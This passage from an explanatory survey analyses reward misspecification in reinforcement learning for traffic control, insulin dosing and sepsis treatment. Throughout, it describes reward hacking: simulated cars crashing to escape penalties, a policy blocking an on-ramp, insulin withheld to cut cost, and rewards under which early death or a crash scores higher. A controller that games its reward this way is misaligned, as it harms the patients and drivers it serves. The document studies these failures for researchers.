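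The project found its worst reward faults in simulation, before any real car used those rewards. But the simulator could not have revealed every fault, because it modelled a single lane of cars following a recorded drive, with other cars sometimes cutting in or leaving. It had no on-ramp where a driver could be left waiting, and the reward counted fuel only for the controlled car and the cars behind it.

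### Did the researchers choose a proxy that would fail?

The researchers engineered these failures to some extent. Pan and colleagues set out to build misspecified rewards, so three failures out of four is not an estimate of how often traffic rewards fail in practice. *Correlated Proxies* adjusted its training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking occurred, because it needed a failure to test remedies on. Its results show that the failure is possible and can be severe, but not that an engineer using ordinary settings would run into it.

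However, average speed is hardly a contrived choice. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes a standard way to document rewards, includes a hypothetical motorway system inspired by earlier work with Flow, the traffic framework used for the merge. Its reward is

r(t) = ‖v_des‖ − ‖v_des − v(t)‖ − α Σ max(h_max − h_i(t), 0)

The first two terms are highest when the traffic's speed v(t) matches a desired speed v_des. The last term penalises controlled cars that follow too closely. Here h_i is the gap in front of car i, h_max is the gap below which the penalty starts, and α is the penalty's weight.

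Whether this formula encourages blocking depends on what v(t) means. In the example of the 20 cars, let the desired speed be 25 metres per second. If v(t) is the average speed, blocking misses the target by 2.5 and merging by 5, so blocking scores better. If v(t) is a list of every car's speed and the bars mean ordinary Euclidean distance, blocking misses by 35.4 and merging by 22.4, so merging scores better. The second version squares each car's shortfall, which penalises a stopped car much more heavily, but it can still favour blocking. If merging slowed all 20 cars to 18 metres per second, and stopping just one let the other 19 drive at 25, blocking would miss by 25.0 and merging by 31.3.

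Some traffic researchers have since stopped shaping rewards by hand. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses rewards that add up to the objective itself over a run, with a large penalty for collisions where the simulator does not prevent them. This removes the mismatch between speed and travel time, provided the designer wants the shortest average journey regardless of which drivers have to wait.

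The early Interstate 24 rewards are the best evidence that reward misspecification is not limited to contrived examples. Engineers wrote them for a system meant to work on a public road, and their first attempt still produced simulated cars that crashed to avoid penalties. Anyone watching that simulation would know that something was wrong. A policy that blocks a ramp is easier to miss because it raises average speed, the measure its designers chose to watch.

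## Scoring blood glucose: health, cost and the price of a low reading

In insulin dosing, designers watch time in range most closely. The simplest glucose reward measures it directly, giving 1 point for each reading from 70 to 180 mg/dL and 0 for any other, so the average reward equals the time in range. But a reading of 185, which is barely a problem, gets the same 0 as a reading of 35, at which a patient may lose consciousness. A policy therefore gets no more reward for turning a severe low into a mild one, or for bringing glucose down from 400 to 200.

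### Turning a reading into a number

Many designers therefore grade the readings, often by cutting the glucose scale into pieces. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to adjust the background insulin of simulated patients. Their reward for the next reading, g, was:

| Reading (mg/dL) | Reward |
|---|---|
| 90 to 140 | 1 |
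| 70 to 90, or 140 to 180 | 0.1 |
| 180 to 300 | −0.4 − (g − 180)/200 |
| 30 to 70 | −0.6 + (g − 70)/100 |
| Below 30 or above 300 | −1 |

Khamesian and colleagues also use straight lines, but set no minimum score. Their glucose score peaks at 100 points for a reading of 125 mg/dL and falls to 0 at 70 and 180. It then drops by 7 points for each mg/dL below 70 and by 2 points for each mg/dL above 180.

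Other designers borrow a risk scale from medicine. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues published the best-known one in 2000, for analysing records of glucose readings:

risk(g) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

For a reading of 50 mg/dL, the natural logarithm is 3.912, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.387. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.994, and multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.500. Squaring this gives 2.25, and multiplying by 10 gives a risk of 22.5. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, where a few mg/dL matter a great deal, and compresses the high end. Risk is zero at about 112.5, nearly the same at 70 as at 180, and about 100 at both 20 and 600.

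Magni and colleagues proposed a similar scale in 2007 that treats lows much more severely, and Fox and colleagues chose it for their reward:

risk(g) = 10 × [3.55 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

This version corrects the formula printed in their paper, which does not produce the risk of 25 that they state for readings of 70 and 280 mg/dL. The printed formula puts the lowest risk at about 3 mg/dL, so a policy trained on it would push blood glucose toward a fatally low level. The error is almost certainly only in the printing, because the median risks they report are all below 9, and the printed formula would give risks in the hundreds for any healthy reading.

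The next table shows the scores of four readings under each reward, with the two risks negated so that higher is always better. The units differ, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reading (mg/dL) | In range or not | Zhu and colleagues | Khamesian and colleagues | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −0.80 | −140 | −22.5 | −56 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | −7.8 | −25 |
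| 140 | 1 | 1.00 | 73 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 250 | 0 | −0.75 | −140 | −22.4 | −18 |

Each column implies a trade-off between low and high readings. In every column except the last, going from 140 to 50 loses the same number of points as going from 140 to 250, or nearly the same. A policy trained on any of those four rewards would therefore accept about one reading of 50 to avoid one of 250. A policy trained on the Magni scale would accept a reading of 50 only if that avoided more than three readings of 250.

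Most doctors would probably not accept one more low reading in exchange for one fewer high reading, since a reading of 50 can become an emergency within the hour. The Kovatchev scale was a tool for summarising a patient's past readings. When it is used as a reward, training will favour policies that exchange one kind of reading for another whenever that improves the total.

### What the piecewise reward allows

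The reward that Zhu and colleagues used gives a reading of 54 a score of −0.6 − 0.16 = −0.76. A reading of 252 scores −0.4 − 0.36, which is also −0.76. Readings of 30 and 300 both score −1, and nothing beyond them scores any worse. (During training the simulator restarts outside those limits, so the effect of reaching them also depends on how the end of a run is scored.)

The piecewise reward treats glucose readings of 54 and 252 alike. The Kovatchev scale also rates them similarly, with 252 slightly riskier at 22.9 against 18.5. The two differ at the extremes, where the Kovatchev scale rates a reading of 30 at 59 and a reading of 300 at 34, while the piecewise reward treats them as equal.

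The bonus for good readings can also offset long periods of dangerously low glucose. Moving from 200 to 120 gains 1.5 points per reading, but falling from 200 to 45 loses only 0.35. Without discounting, a policy that kept a patient at 45 for four-fifths of the day and at 120 for the rest would average −0.48, while one that held the patient at a steady 200 would average −0.50. Glucose cannot change that abruptly, and no real controller would produce such a day. Still, the formula ranks a day spent mostly in an emergency above a mediocre but stable one, whereas both risk scales rate the steady 200 as far better.

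Duration also matters because the return sums over readings. Two hours at 252 after a large meal produce 24 readings and lose 18.2 points, while twenty minutes at 54 produce four readings and lose 3.0. A policy could therefore score higher by giving a large early dose that prevents the high, even if the dose causes five such lows. The total penalty is also the same for one two-hour low as for six separate twenty-minute lows at the same level, although the long one is probably more dangerous. All the glucose scores above have this weakness because each is calculated from one reading at a time.

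In the experiments, these trades did not show up as more time with low glucose. Across ten virtual adults, time in range rose from 77.6 per cent under a conventional scheme, which suspends insulin when glucose is low, to 80.9 per cent under the learned policy, while time below 70 fell from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent. Across ten virtual adolescents, time in range rose from 55.5 to 65.9 per cent and time below 70 fell from 6.9 to 5.5 per cent.

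The reward may have contributed little to this result, however. The policy could only switch the background insulin off or set it to between half and twice the patient's usual rate, while a standard calculator chose the larger doses for meals. When the researchers adapted the policy to each patient, a fixed rule also stopped insulin when glucose was below 80. A policy that also controlled meal doses would have more opportunity to exploit the reward.

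Zhu and colleagues chose their formula after testing four versions on an average virtual adult whose pump could also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The first version gave −10 to readings below 30 or above 300, and reached 75 per cent time in range. They then limited all rewards to between −1 and 1 to make training more stable, which raised time in range to 88 per cent but removed the only large penalty for an extreme low. Adding slopes lowered the figure to 86 per cent, and adjusting them raised it to 93 per cent. Zhu and colleagues compared the four versions only by time in range, which does not show whether an improvement came from fewer lows or fewer highs.

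### What happens when researchers change the reward

A more direct test is to train the same algorithm on several rewards and compare the policies. *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* did this with nine rewards on one virtual patient. Each test run lasted 36 hours and included four meals, and the patient misjudged the carbohydrates in them by up to 30 per cent. The policy controlled the pump between meals, so when glucose was low the most it could do was switch the insulin off. These are six of the results, with "low" meaning below 72 mg/dL:

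| Reward | In range (%) | Low (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard fixed insulin plan) | 83.5 | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| In range or not | 86.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared distance from 108 mg/dL | 89.8 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Kovatchev risk | 86.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Heavy penalty for lows, none for highs | 88.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Squared distance from a gradual path back to target | 89.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 |

The squared distance from 108 produced the most time in range, but it left the patient low for the equivalent of an hour a day. The gradual path had no lows, and its time in range was less than one percentage point lower. Rewarding time in range directly produced less time in range than the squared distance did, and the most lows of all nine rewards. The Kovatchev risk also increased lows compared with the fixed plan, which is consistent with its one-for-one weighting.

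The same reward can appear to cause lows or prevent them, depending on the treatment it is compared with. In a second experiment, the patient took more insulin with each meal, and the fixed plan left glucose low 14.7 per cent of the time. Every learned policy reduced this figure. It fell to 4.9 per cent with the in-range reward, 2.5 per cent with the squared distance, 1.6 per cent with the Kovatchev risk and 0.1 per cent with the gradual path. The squared distance again had the highest time in range, at 92.8 per cent.

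The exact ranking of the nine rewards is not very reliable, because the study used only one virtual patient and the reported spread is between test runs, not repeated trainings. Rewards that penalised low glucose heavily produced fewer lows but usually more highs. This pattern is more believable than the ranking because it held at both meal doses.

Fox and colleagues report the same pattern in 30 virtual patients. They tried rewards based on time in range and on distance from a target, but preferred the Magni risk because it led to fewer lows. When the system knew about meals in advance, the median share of time spent low was 0.0 per cent under their learned policy and 3.2 per cent under a conventional controller. The median share of time spent high was 22.4 per cent under the learned policy and 18.7 per cent under the controller. They had tuned both to minimise the Magni risk, so the difference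 reflects how well each met that objective, which the learned policy did partly by allowing more highs.

Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, viewed the Magni risk less favourably. They work at Diabeloop, which makes the DBLG1 insulin system, and had the records of 100 of the system's users. Before training anything, they summed each candidate reward over each patient's day and checked how closely the total followed clinical measures such as time in range and time below 70. The Magni risk and a triangle-shaped reward followed these two measures least closely.

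That test favours rewards that resemble the measures used to judge them. Time below 70 counts readings of 69 and 40 equally, while the Magni risk penalises 40 much more. That larger penalty makes the scale attractive, but it may also explain the weak correlation. The records also come from an existing controller under which patients spent only 1.3 per cent of the time below 70, so they contain few of the situations in which the rewards differ most. Fox and colleagues examined how trained policies behaved, which is closer to what a designer needs to know, but they published no figures for the rewards they rejected.

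Beolet and colleagues also trained policies, and found that the in-range reward was "not informative enough" at high glucose. Some policies trained on it failed to bring glucose down after meals. This is to be expected, because the reward is the same at 350 as at 200. If a dose only lowers glucose from 350 to 250 over the next hour, the reward doesn't change, and the policy can learn that the dose helped only if glucose later reaches 180.

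The reward used to personalise policies to individual patients came from Zhu and colleagues. With the best general policy, trained on the patient records, simulated patients spent 74.4 per cent of the time in range and 2.7 per cent low, against 69.9 and 3.6 per cent with the existing controller. As in the earlier work, dosing did not depend on the reward alone. A meal calculator handled the largest doses, and a separate rule cut off all insulin whenever it predicted low glucose.

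A reward inspired by the Kovatchev scale can also lead a policy to allow more high readings. Logé, Le Pennec and Amadou-Boubacar (2020), in *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that advised three virtual adults on their insulin before each meal. For one of them, time below 70 fell from 8 per cent to zero, but time above 350 rose from 4 to 6 per cent. The policy had mainly learned to give less insulin at dinner, which prevents lows during the night. Avoiding those lows may well justify the extra highs, but readings above 350 are serious too.

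The timing of the reward may have contributed. Logé and colleagues describe the reward as a function of the glucose reading taken before each meal. If they used that reward in training, it would not penalize a spike after lunch that had passed by the next meal. That would be a scope error of the kind Pan and colleagues describe for traffic.

No glucose score has become standard, as Khamesian and colleagues complained in 2026 when they introduced another. Their reward adds terms for meals, injections, sleep, stability and repeated actions. They cap each of these terms to prevent a policy from exploiting it, but leave the glucose penalties uncapped, so an extreme reading can still outweigh them. The glucose penalties are less cautious about low readings than they look. They take away 7 points for each mg/dL below the range and 2 for each mg/dL above it, so a reading of 50, which is 20 mg/dL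 too low, loses the same 140 points as a reading of 250, which is 70 mg/dL too high.

### How much insulin is a hospital visit worth?

All these rewards are meant to measure health, but a patient may also care about money. Pan and colleagues pointed out that a poorer patient may prefer the treatment with the lowest expected cost to the one with the lowest medical risk. Their glucose experiment therefore uses expected cost as the true reward and medical risk as the proxy. They priced an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32.

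Suppose a policy uses U more units of insulin than another and prevents V more emergency visits. It is cheaper only if

0.32 × U < 1,350 × V

Dividing both sides by 0.32 gives a break-even point of about 4,219 extra units for each visit avoided. The 100 patients in the Diabeloop records used an average of 44 units a day, so 4,219 units would last the average patient about 96 days. A policy that raised that patient's daily dose by a tenth would have to prevent one emergency visit every 2.6 years to pay for itself.

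In the simulator, larger networks lowered the risk score further than smaller ones but gave more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved on medical visits. The true reward, which is based on cost, therefore fell as networks grew, though without a sudden switch like the one in the highway driving task.

The result depends on which costs are included. If the patient paid full price for insulin but only $150 for the emergency visit, with insurance covering the rest, the break-even point would fall to 469 units. An insurer responsible for the same patient for decades would have to include kidney disease, eye disease and other damage from high glucose, which neither the insulin price nor the emergency visit price covers. The true reward in this experiment is therefore also narrow in scope, since extra insulin that looks wasteful over twenty days could be worth its price over twenty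 years.

### The same experiment with the labels exchanged

*Correlated Proxies* reversed the roles in the same task, with health as the true reward and a proxy that favours saving money on insulin. The median health score after training on that proxy was −599.0 thousand, far below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. The five runs trained on the proxy had very similar final scores, so the low median was not due to one unlucky run.

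If each total covers the 5,760 steps that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, the average risk per reading was about 12.6 under the base policy, 7.5 after training on health and 104 after training on cost. The lower two figures are similar to those Fox and colleagues found on the Magni scale for a conventional controller (8.9) and a learned policy (6.5), which suggests that both studies used the same scale or similar ones. On the Magni scale, a patient whose glucose stayed at about 590 mg/dL would have an average risk of 104. A real patient with so little insulin would be at risk of diabetic ketoacidosis long before the twenty days were over.

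This proxy had looked reasonable beforehand because, under the base policy, steps with a better proxy reward also tended to have a better health score. This is probably because a conventional controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so the expensive steps are usually the unhealthy ones. But that insulin was also bringing the glucose down. A policy that cuts spending on insulin leaves high glucose untreated, so it can worsen health while improving the proxy reward, the opposite of the correlation seen under ordinary care.

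As in the traffic experiment, the researchers chose settings that would produce reward hacking, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it would happen by accident. A pump that withholds insulin to reduce cost is unlikely to reach the market, but a milder preference for low cost, among several other reward terms, would be harder to notice.

### Who decides which reward is the true one?

One of the two studies treats health as a faulty proxy for cost, and the other treats cost as a faulty proxy for health. These views are compatible, because if no policy is best for both objectives, the best policy for health costs more than necessary and the cheapest policy is worse for health than necessary. Each objective is then a misspecified proxy for the other, by the definition given earlier. The researchers chose which objective to call the "true reward" before training began. Pan and colleagues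 are not quite consistent about this choice, since their summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk, while their text gives the true reward as cost.

The two failures are not equally bad, though. Under the first policy a patient pays more for better glucose control, while under the second the patient may die. The definition of misspecification doesn't capture this difference, because it depends only on whether the true reward is lower than it could have been. Most people would call the second policy a disaster and the first a debatable expense, based on a judgement about health and money that appears in neither formula.

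People can reasonably differ on that judgement. A clinician might give most weight to avoiding lows, because a severe one can kill overnight. An insurer might compare hospital bills with the price of insulin. A patient who lives alone may accept higher glucose for safer nights, while another may worry more about losing their sight in thirty years. A patient who cannot afford the recommended dose may ration it, in which case a cheaper plan they can follow could leave them healthier.

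Existing products leave some of this choice to the user. People with the DBLG1 system can adjust some of its settings to their preferences, though Beolet and colleagues note that the changes may or may not improve the clinical measures. Unless its designers build in a similar adjustment, a policy trained on a single fixed reward applies the same penalty for a low reading to every patient, set by whoever wrote the formula.

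## Delayed effects, discounting and how an episode ends

Even when the score for each glucose reading is fixed, including the penalty for a low one, the dosing it favours can depend on how long insulin keeps working, how much later readings count and what happens to the total score if the patient dies.

### Insulin that is still working

Most reinforcement-learning methods rely on the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything needed to predict what an action will do. A glucose reading alone does not satisfy this assumption. Two patients may both be at 180 mg/dL when one took five units of insulin half an hour ago and the other took none. The first patient's glucose is about to fall steeply, but a policy that receives only the glucose reading has to give both patients the same dose.

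Suppose such a policy gives one unit every five minutes for as long as glucose is high. Insulin acts slowly, so the readings barely move at first and the policy keeps dosing. If 5 per cent of the active insulin wears off at each step, about 9.2 units are still active after an hour. By the time glucose looks normal, the patient has far too much active insulin, a problem known as insulin stacking.

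Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, name two obstacles, the delay before a drug acts and the length of time it goes on acting. Their remedy deals only with the second. They add one number to the state, a running total of past doses that shrinks at each step:

e_t = λe_{t−1} + a_{t−1}

Here a_{t−1} is the previous dose, e_t is the amount still active, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share that remains after one step. The formula assumes that separate doses add up. It also treats each dose as strongest at the start, which ignores the delay before insulin peaks.

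The test of this idea used one virtual adult, under easier conditions than usual. The sensor had no noise, doses were whole numbers from 0 to 5, and a run ended as soon as glucose left the range from 70 to 200. Each reading between 100 and 150 earned 10 points, larger doses brought larger penalties, and a run that ended early lost 100 points.

Three networks trained on this reward behaved differently. The first received only the current glucose reading. During training it tended to bring high glucose down fast, overdose and end the run with a low, and it settled on giving the smallest dose at every step. The second also received a history of past doses and earned far more reward, but it often overdosed after meals. The third received the running total instead of the history. It earned about as much as the second, gave one unit at a time and held back while earlier insulin was still active.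 None of its test runs ended in a low.

The reward was the same for every network, so the first network's trouble probably came from missing information. The evidence for this is weak, because each policy had only ten test runs on a single patient and the second network overdosed even with a dose history. Basu and colleagues warn that they observed the third network's caution but cannot guarantee it.

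They also argue that a policy needs only the latest reading and the active insulin, not the four hours of history that Fox and colleagues supplied. That may hold only without sensor noise. Beolet and colleagues, who trained on real patients' records, got their best results from a state that included active insulin, undigested carbohydrate, the patient's daily insulin total, the time of day and an hour of past readings and doses.

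### How quickly later readings stop counting

A policy that knows about active insulin may still give little weight to what that insulin will do. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step every five minutes, later rewards lose weight as follows:

| Time ahead | Steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 36 | 0.70 |
| 5 hours 45 minutes | 69 | 0.50 |
| 8 hours | 96 | 0.38 |
| 1 day | 288 | 0.06 |
| 1 week | 2,016 | 0.000000002 |

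Beolet and colleagues defend a discount factor γ of 0.99. By a common rule of thumb, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), here 100 steps or about eight hours, which is close to the longest time that a meal or a dose affects glucose. Fox and colleagues chose 0.99 because it worked well on validation data. With this value, the policy can account for most of a dose's effects, but it gives later effects less weight.

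Suppose a bedtime dose spares the patient a reading of 250 at 11 p.m. but causes a reading of 50 at 4.45 a.m., 69 steps later. On the Magni scale, the low reading is about 3.2 times as bad as the high one, but discounting halves its relative weight, so it counts as 1.6 times as bad. On the Kovatchev scale, which rates the two readings almost equally, the low would count half as much as the high. The policy can switch the pump off at 3 a.m. when readings fall, but by then the insulin is already in the body. A designer who wants to protect patients overnight therefore has to penalise lows more heavily than the risk scale does.

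The return leaves out long-term harm completely. The discount factor would have to be about 0.9999997 for eye or kidney damage twenty years away to count half as much as immediate harm, and the simulators don't model such damage. The penalty for each high glucose reading therefore has to stand in for it. If a designer reduces that penalty to prevent lows, no later term in the return will make up for the change.

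The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. With four-hour steps, which are common in research on hospital patients, a factor of 0.99 halves the value of a reward that arrives 11.5 days later.

### When an early death scores better

A run, or episode, can end early if the patient dies or the car crashes. The policy then collects no more rewards, which is equivalent to scoring zero on every remaining step. If every ordinary step scores zero or less, the policy can't score higher on those remaining steps by keeping the run going.

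If a patient has 1,000 steps left and each scores −1, surviving adds −1,000 to the return and dying immediately adds nothing, so a policy that maximises the return would kill the patient. The designer can prevent this by subtracting more than 1,000 points for a death. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 1,000 steps add up to only about −100, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

Fox and colleagues recognised this danger in their own reward, which is the negative of a risk score, and subtracted 100,000 points if glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. That penalty is ample at their discount factor, because a controller that kept a patient at 10 mg/dL forever, where the risk is about 402, would lose only about 40,200 points. Without discounting, the penalty might be too small, because a controller that kept a patient at 250 mg/dL for twenty days would lose slightly more than 100,000 points.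 The penalty and the discount factor have to suit each other, and the researchers tuned them together.

On six virtual patients, the penalty cut the share of ten-day test runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. But training was still unreliable. Across all the patients, almost half of the test runs failed in this way with the policy from the end of training, and nearly a fifth failed with the version of the policy that had the lowest risk on validation data. The rate dropped to 0.07 per cent only after the researchers excluded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL during validation.

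To adapt a trained policy to a new patient, the researchers dropped the penalty and instead added 100 points to every step. Any reading between about 36 and 573 mg/dL then scores above zero, so each further step the patient survives in that range adds to the total reward. Adding a constant can change which policy is best when a policy can end a run early. If all runs had the same length, every policy would gain the same amount and their ranking would stay the same.

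Stopping a run at a fixed time can also cause problems. Fox and colleagues found that training in periods that were too short could produce dangerous policies. They do not explain why, but one possibility is that a large insulin dose near the end improves the last glucose readings, while the low blood sugar it causes comes after scoring stops.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) lists a glucose reward with a far larger penalty for death, ten trillion points. The worst possible readings over twenty days would lose only about ten million, so dying early can never score higher than surviving. But a one-in-a-million change in the chance of death then affects the expected reward about as much as twenty days of the worst possible readings.

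Their second glucose reward, based on cost, penalizes insulin and readings below 70 but not high glucose. The penalty for the patient's death is therefore the only reason to give insulin. A policy can leave glucose extremely high as long as the patient survives twenty days, which resembles the result of training on cost in *Correlated Proxies*.

One of the driving rewards in the same paper becomes zero after a collision. Before that, a step earns up to 1 point for traffic near the target speed and loses points for following too closely or for accelerating or braking hard. If the controlled cars brake at an average of 1.5 metres per second squared, they lose 1.4 points, so even with traffic at the target speed, the step scores less than the zero given for a collision.

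If the collision also ends the run, the incentive depends on the rewards from the remaining steps. With 200 smooth steps left at 0.7 points each, a crash gives up 140 points. If those steps would instead average −0.2 in a jam, the crash avoids losing 40 points. The paper treats this formula as a true reward, a standard for judging other rewards, but the formula itself can favour a crash.

The first two Interstate 24 rewards had the same weakness. The second included a bonus of one point per step, but the penalties were presumably often larger.

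### Sepsis: one score at the end

In some treatments the important result is known only at the end, and a death is an event recorded in the data rather than a simulator's stopping rule. The most studied example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein to maintain blood pressure. If those are not enough, they give vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Patients with sepsis who need vasopressors are in septic shock, and more than 40 per cent of them die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still in dispute.

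Sepsis has no simulator as well accepted as those for glucose, so researchers usually train policies on hospital records. The best-known result is the AI Clinician (2018), which recommends a dose of each treatment every four hours. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), its reward was −100 if the patient died within 90 days, and its discount factor was 0.99. There were no intermediate rewards, so an early death brought no advantage. Discounting mattered little because the average record had only about 14 steps, and a death at the end of it still carried 87 per cent of the full penalty.

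The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* summarises the main finding, which is that patients survived most often when their doses were closest to the recommended ones. This association may not be causal, because patients whose doctors departed from the recommendation may have been sicker in ways the records do not show.

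In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the system for, among other things, neglecting short-term goals, above all avoiding low blood pressure (the usual target is at least 65 mmHg). The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They point out that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and add that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can make long-term survival worse. They chose 90-day survival because it is what matters to patients.

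This is a good argument against making blood pressure the goal, since a policy could reach any target by giving more and more vasopressor. It does not fully answer the objection, because a collapse in blood pressure can kill within hours and a policy that acts every four hours can't respond in between. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and say they chose it partly because of the data available.

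Jeter and colleagues also found that, by the usual method of estimation, giving no drugs often appeared to work better than the doctors' treatment. The AI Clinician's developers answered that this estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They also cited guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care that Gottesman and colleagues, including some of the developers, had published that January.

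A reward given only at the outcome has another weakness, which Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, call "superstitious learning". A robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so the final score is weak evidence of which of the 14 decisions helped. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* defends rewards based only on survival as simpler and less prone to misspecification, even though a policy needs more data to learn from them.

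### Scoring organ failure along the way

Komorowski had already worked on a reward with intermediate scores. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used the records of 17,898 patients and gave 15 points if a patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. Between those endpoints, each four-hour step scored

r = −0.025 × U − 0.125 × ΔSOFA − 2 × tanh(Δlactate)

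SOFA is a standard score for organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Δ means the change since the last step. U is 1 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed, and 0 otherwise. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a change in lactate is worth at most 2 points in one step. Raghu and colleagues wanted these scores to guide learning without outweighing survival.

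The formula doesn't quite match its description. The stated aim was to penalise high SOFA scores, but a patient who stays at 1 loses the same 0.025 points as one who stays at 20. The cap on the lactate term also means that a rise and an equal fall may not cancel out. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, it returns to its starting level, but the rise subtracts 2.0 points and the falls add 6.1. A policy could in principle gain points by making lactate swing up and down. The records cover at most 72 hours, enough for three such cycles, worth about 12 points. Survival and death differ by 30 points, so the cycles could not outweigh a death, and a policy is unlikely to be able to control a real patient's lactate this precisely.

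The trained policy gave vasopressors sparingly, as doctors did, whereas the AI Clinician gave more of them than doctors did. The two projects differed in their methods as well as their rewards, so the rewards may not explain this difference. Among the sickest patients, those whose treatment matched the trained policy's advice did not have the best outcomes, and Raghu and colleagues advise against relying on the policy for such patients.

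*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changed both the formula and the weights of the 2017 reward. At each step it subtracts 0.1 points for every point of the current SOFA score, so a patient who stays at 20 does lose more than one who stays at 1. It subtracts a further 1 point for each one-point rise in SOFA, instead of 0.125, and gives 25 points for survival instead of 15. Relative to survival, a rise in SOFA therefore counts almost five times as much as in the 2017 formula. Both teams report trying several weights before choosing theirs.

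*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still uses the 2017 weights. It adds a 10-point penalty for breaking treatment guidelines, then caps the total at the equivalent of 20 points in either direction to keep training stable. Leaving the intermediate scores aside, the cap changes the score for a death after such a breach from −25 to −20. This halves the guideline penalty in the cases where the breach may have mattered most.

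SOFA itself causes a more serious problem. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the cardiovascular part of the score depends on the dose of vasopressor. Doctors use that dose as a sign of how ill the patient is, which works well when the score only describes patients. On the standard scale, untreated low blood pressure scores 1 point and a high dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, scores 4. A policy rewarded for lowering SOFA can therefore gain by withholding the drug from someone who needs it. The effect is small with the 2017 weights and larger with the 2022 ones.

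*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) goes further by adding a penalty for vasopressor use. But it also sets a separate safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate, because the reward does not fully capture when a patient is unstable.

*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rewards the policy when the patient's predicted odds of death fall. A network makes this prediction from the patient's current measurements, so no one has to choose a weight for each measurement. This ties the reward at each step more closely to survival. But a measurement can predict death without causing it, and a drug that improves such a measurement may not help the patient.

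SOFA has a different limitation as a reward for dosing heparin, which prevents blood clots. *TECM* (2025) studies heparin doses for patients with sepsis after surgery and rejects the ordinary score as too crude. The clotting part of SOFA scores platelet counts in broad bands, so a fall from 149 to 101 (in thousands per microlitre) leaves the score unchanged, while a fall from 101 to 99 adds a point. The study replaces the bands with smooth curves so that small changes affect the score. This gives the policy more feedback after each dose, but the smoother score still measures organ failure, not survival.

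### Comparing the rewards directly

Two studies from 2026 trained the same algorithm on different sepsis rewards, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the reward. Both used past patient records, and neither treated any patients.

Xu and colleagues compared three existing types of reward on 7,501 patients, together with a new one that a language model helped to write. Higher estimated scores are better:

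| Policy | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 |
| Rewarded for survival only | −45.3 |
| Rewarded for both survival and intermediate scores | −17.7 |
| Rewarded for SOFA only | −13.1 |
| New reward | −12.4 |

The survival-only policy scored worst of the four trained policies. But the scores come from another reward formula, written by a different language model, so the ranking measures how well each policy fits that formula, not how many patients would live.

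Xu and colleagues also argue that mixed rewards encourage a policy to keep patients stable without helping them recover. This is the reverse of the early-death problem, because if every stable hour has a positive reward, a longer stay increases the total. Their new reward mainly favors improvement and shrinks over time, so merely staying stable adds nothing. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because it comes largely from scoring existing records with the rewards. They did not observe a policy delaying anyone's recovery.

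They disagree with the AI Clinician's developers about when an episode should end. They think a policy should be rewarded or penalised only for outcomes it can control, and that penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge could teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. They therefore measure survival only to the end of intensive care, so a patient who leaves intensive care alive and dies a week later counts as a success. A longer period would be closer to what patients want but harder to learn from.

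In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to design a reward that captures more than survival. A language model rated each patient's stay from its discharge summary, on a scale from 1 (a rapid, possibly preventable death) to 5 (a good recovery). On 150 summaries, its ratings matched doctors' ratings about as closely as the doctors' ratings matched one another. The researchers trained a reward on these ratings and compared it with three others, based on survival alone, on SOFA and lactate, and on vital signs, using 25,370 stays.

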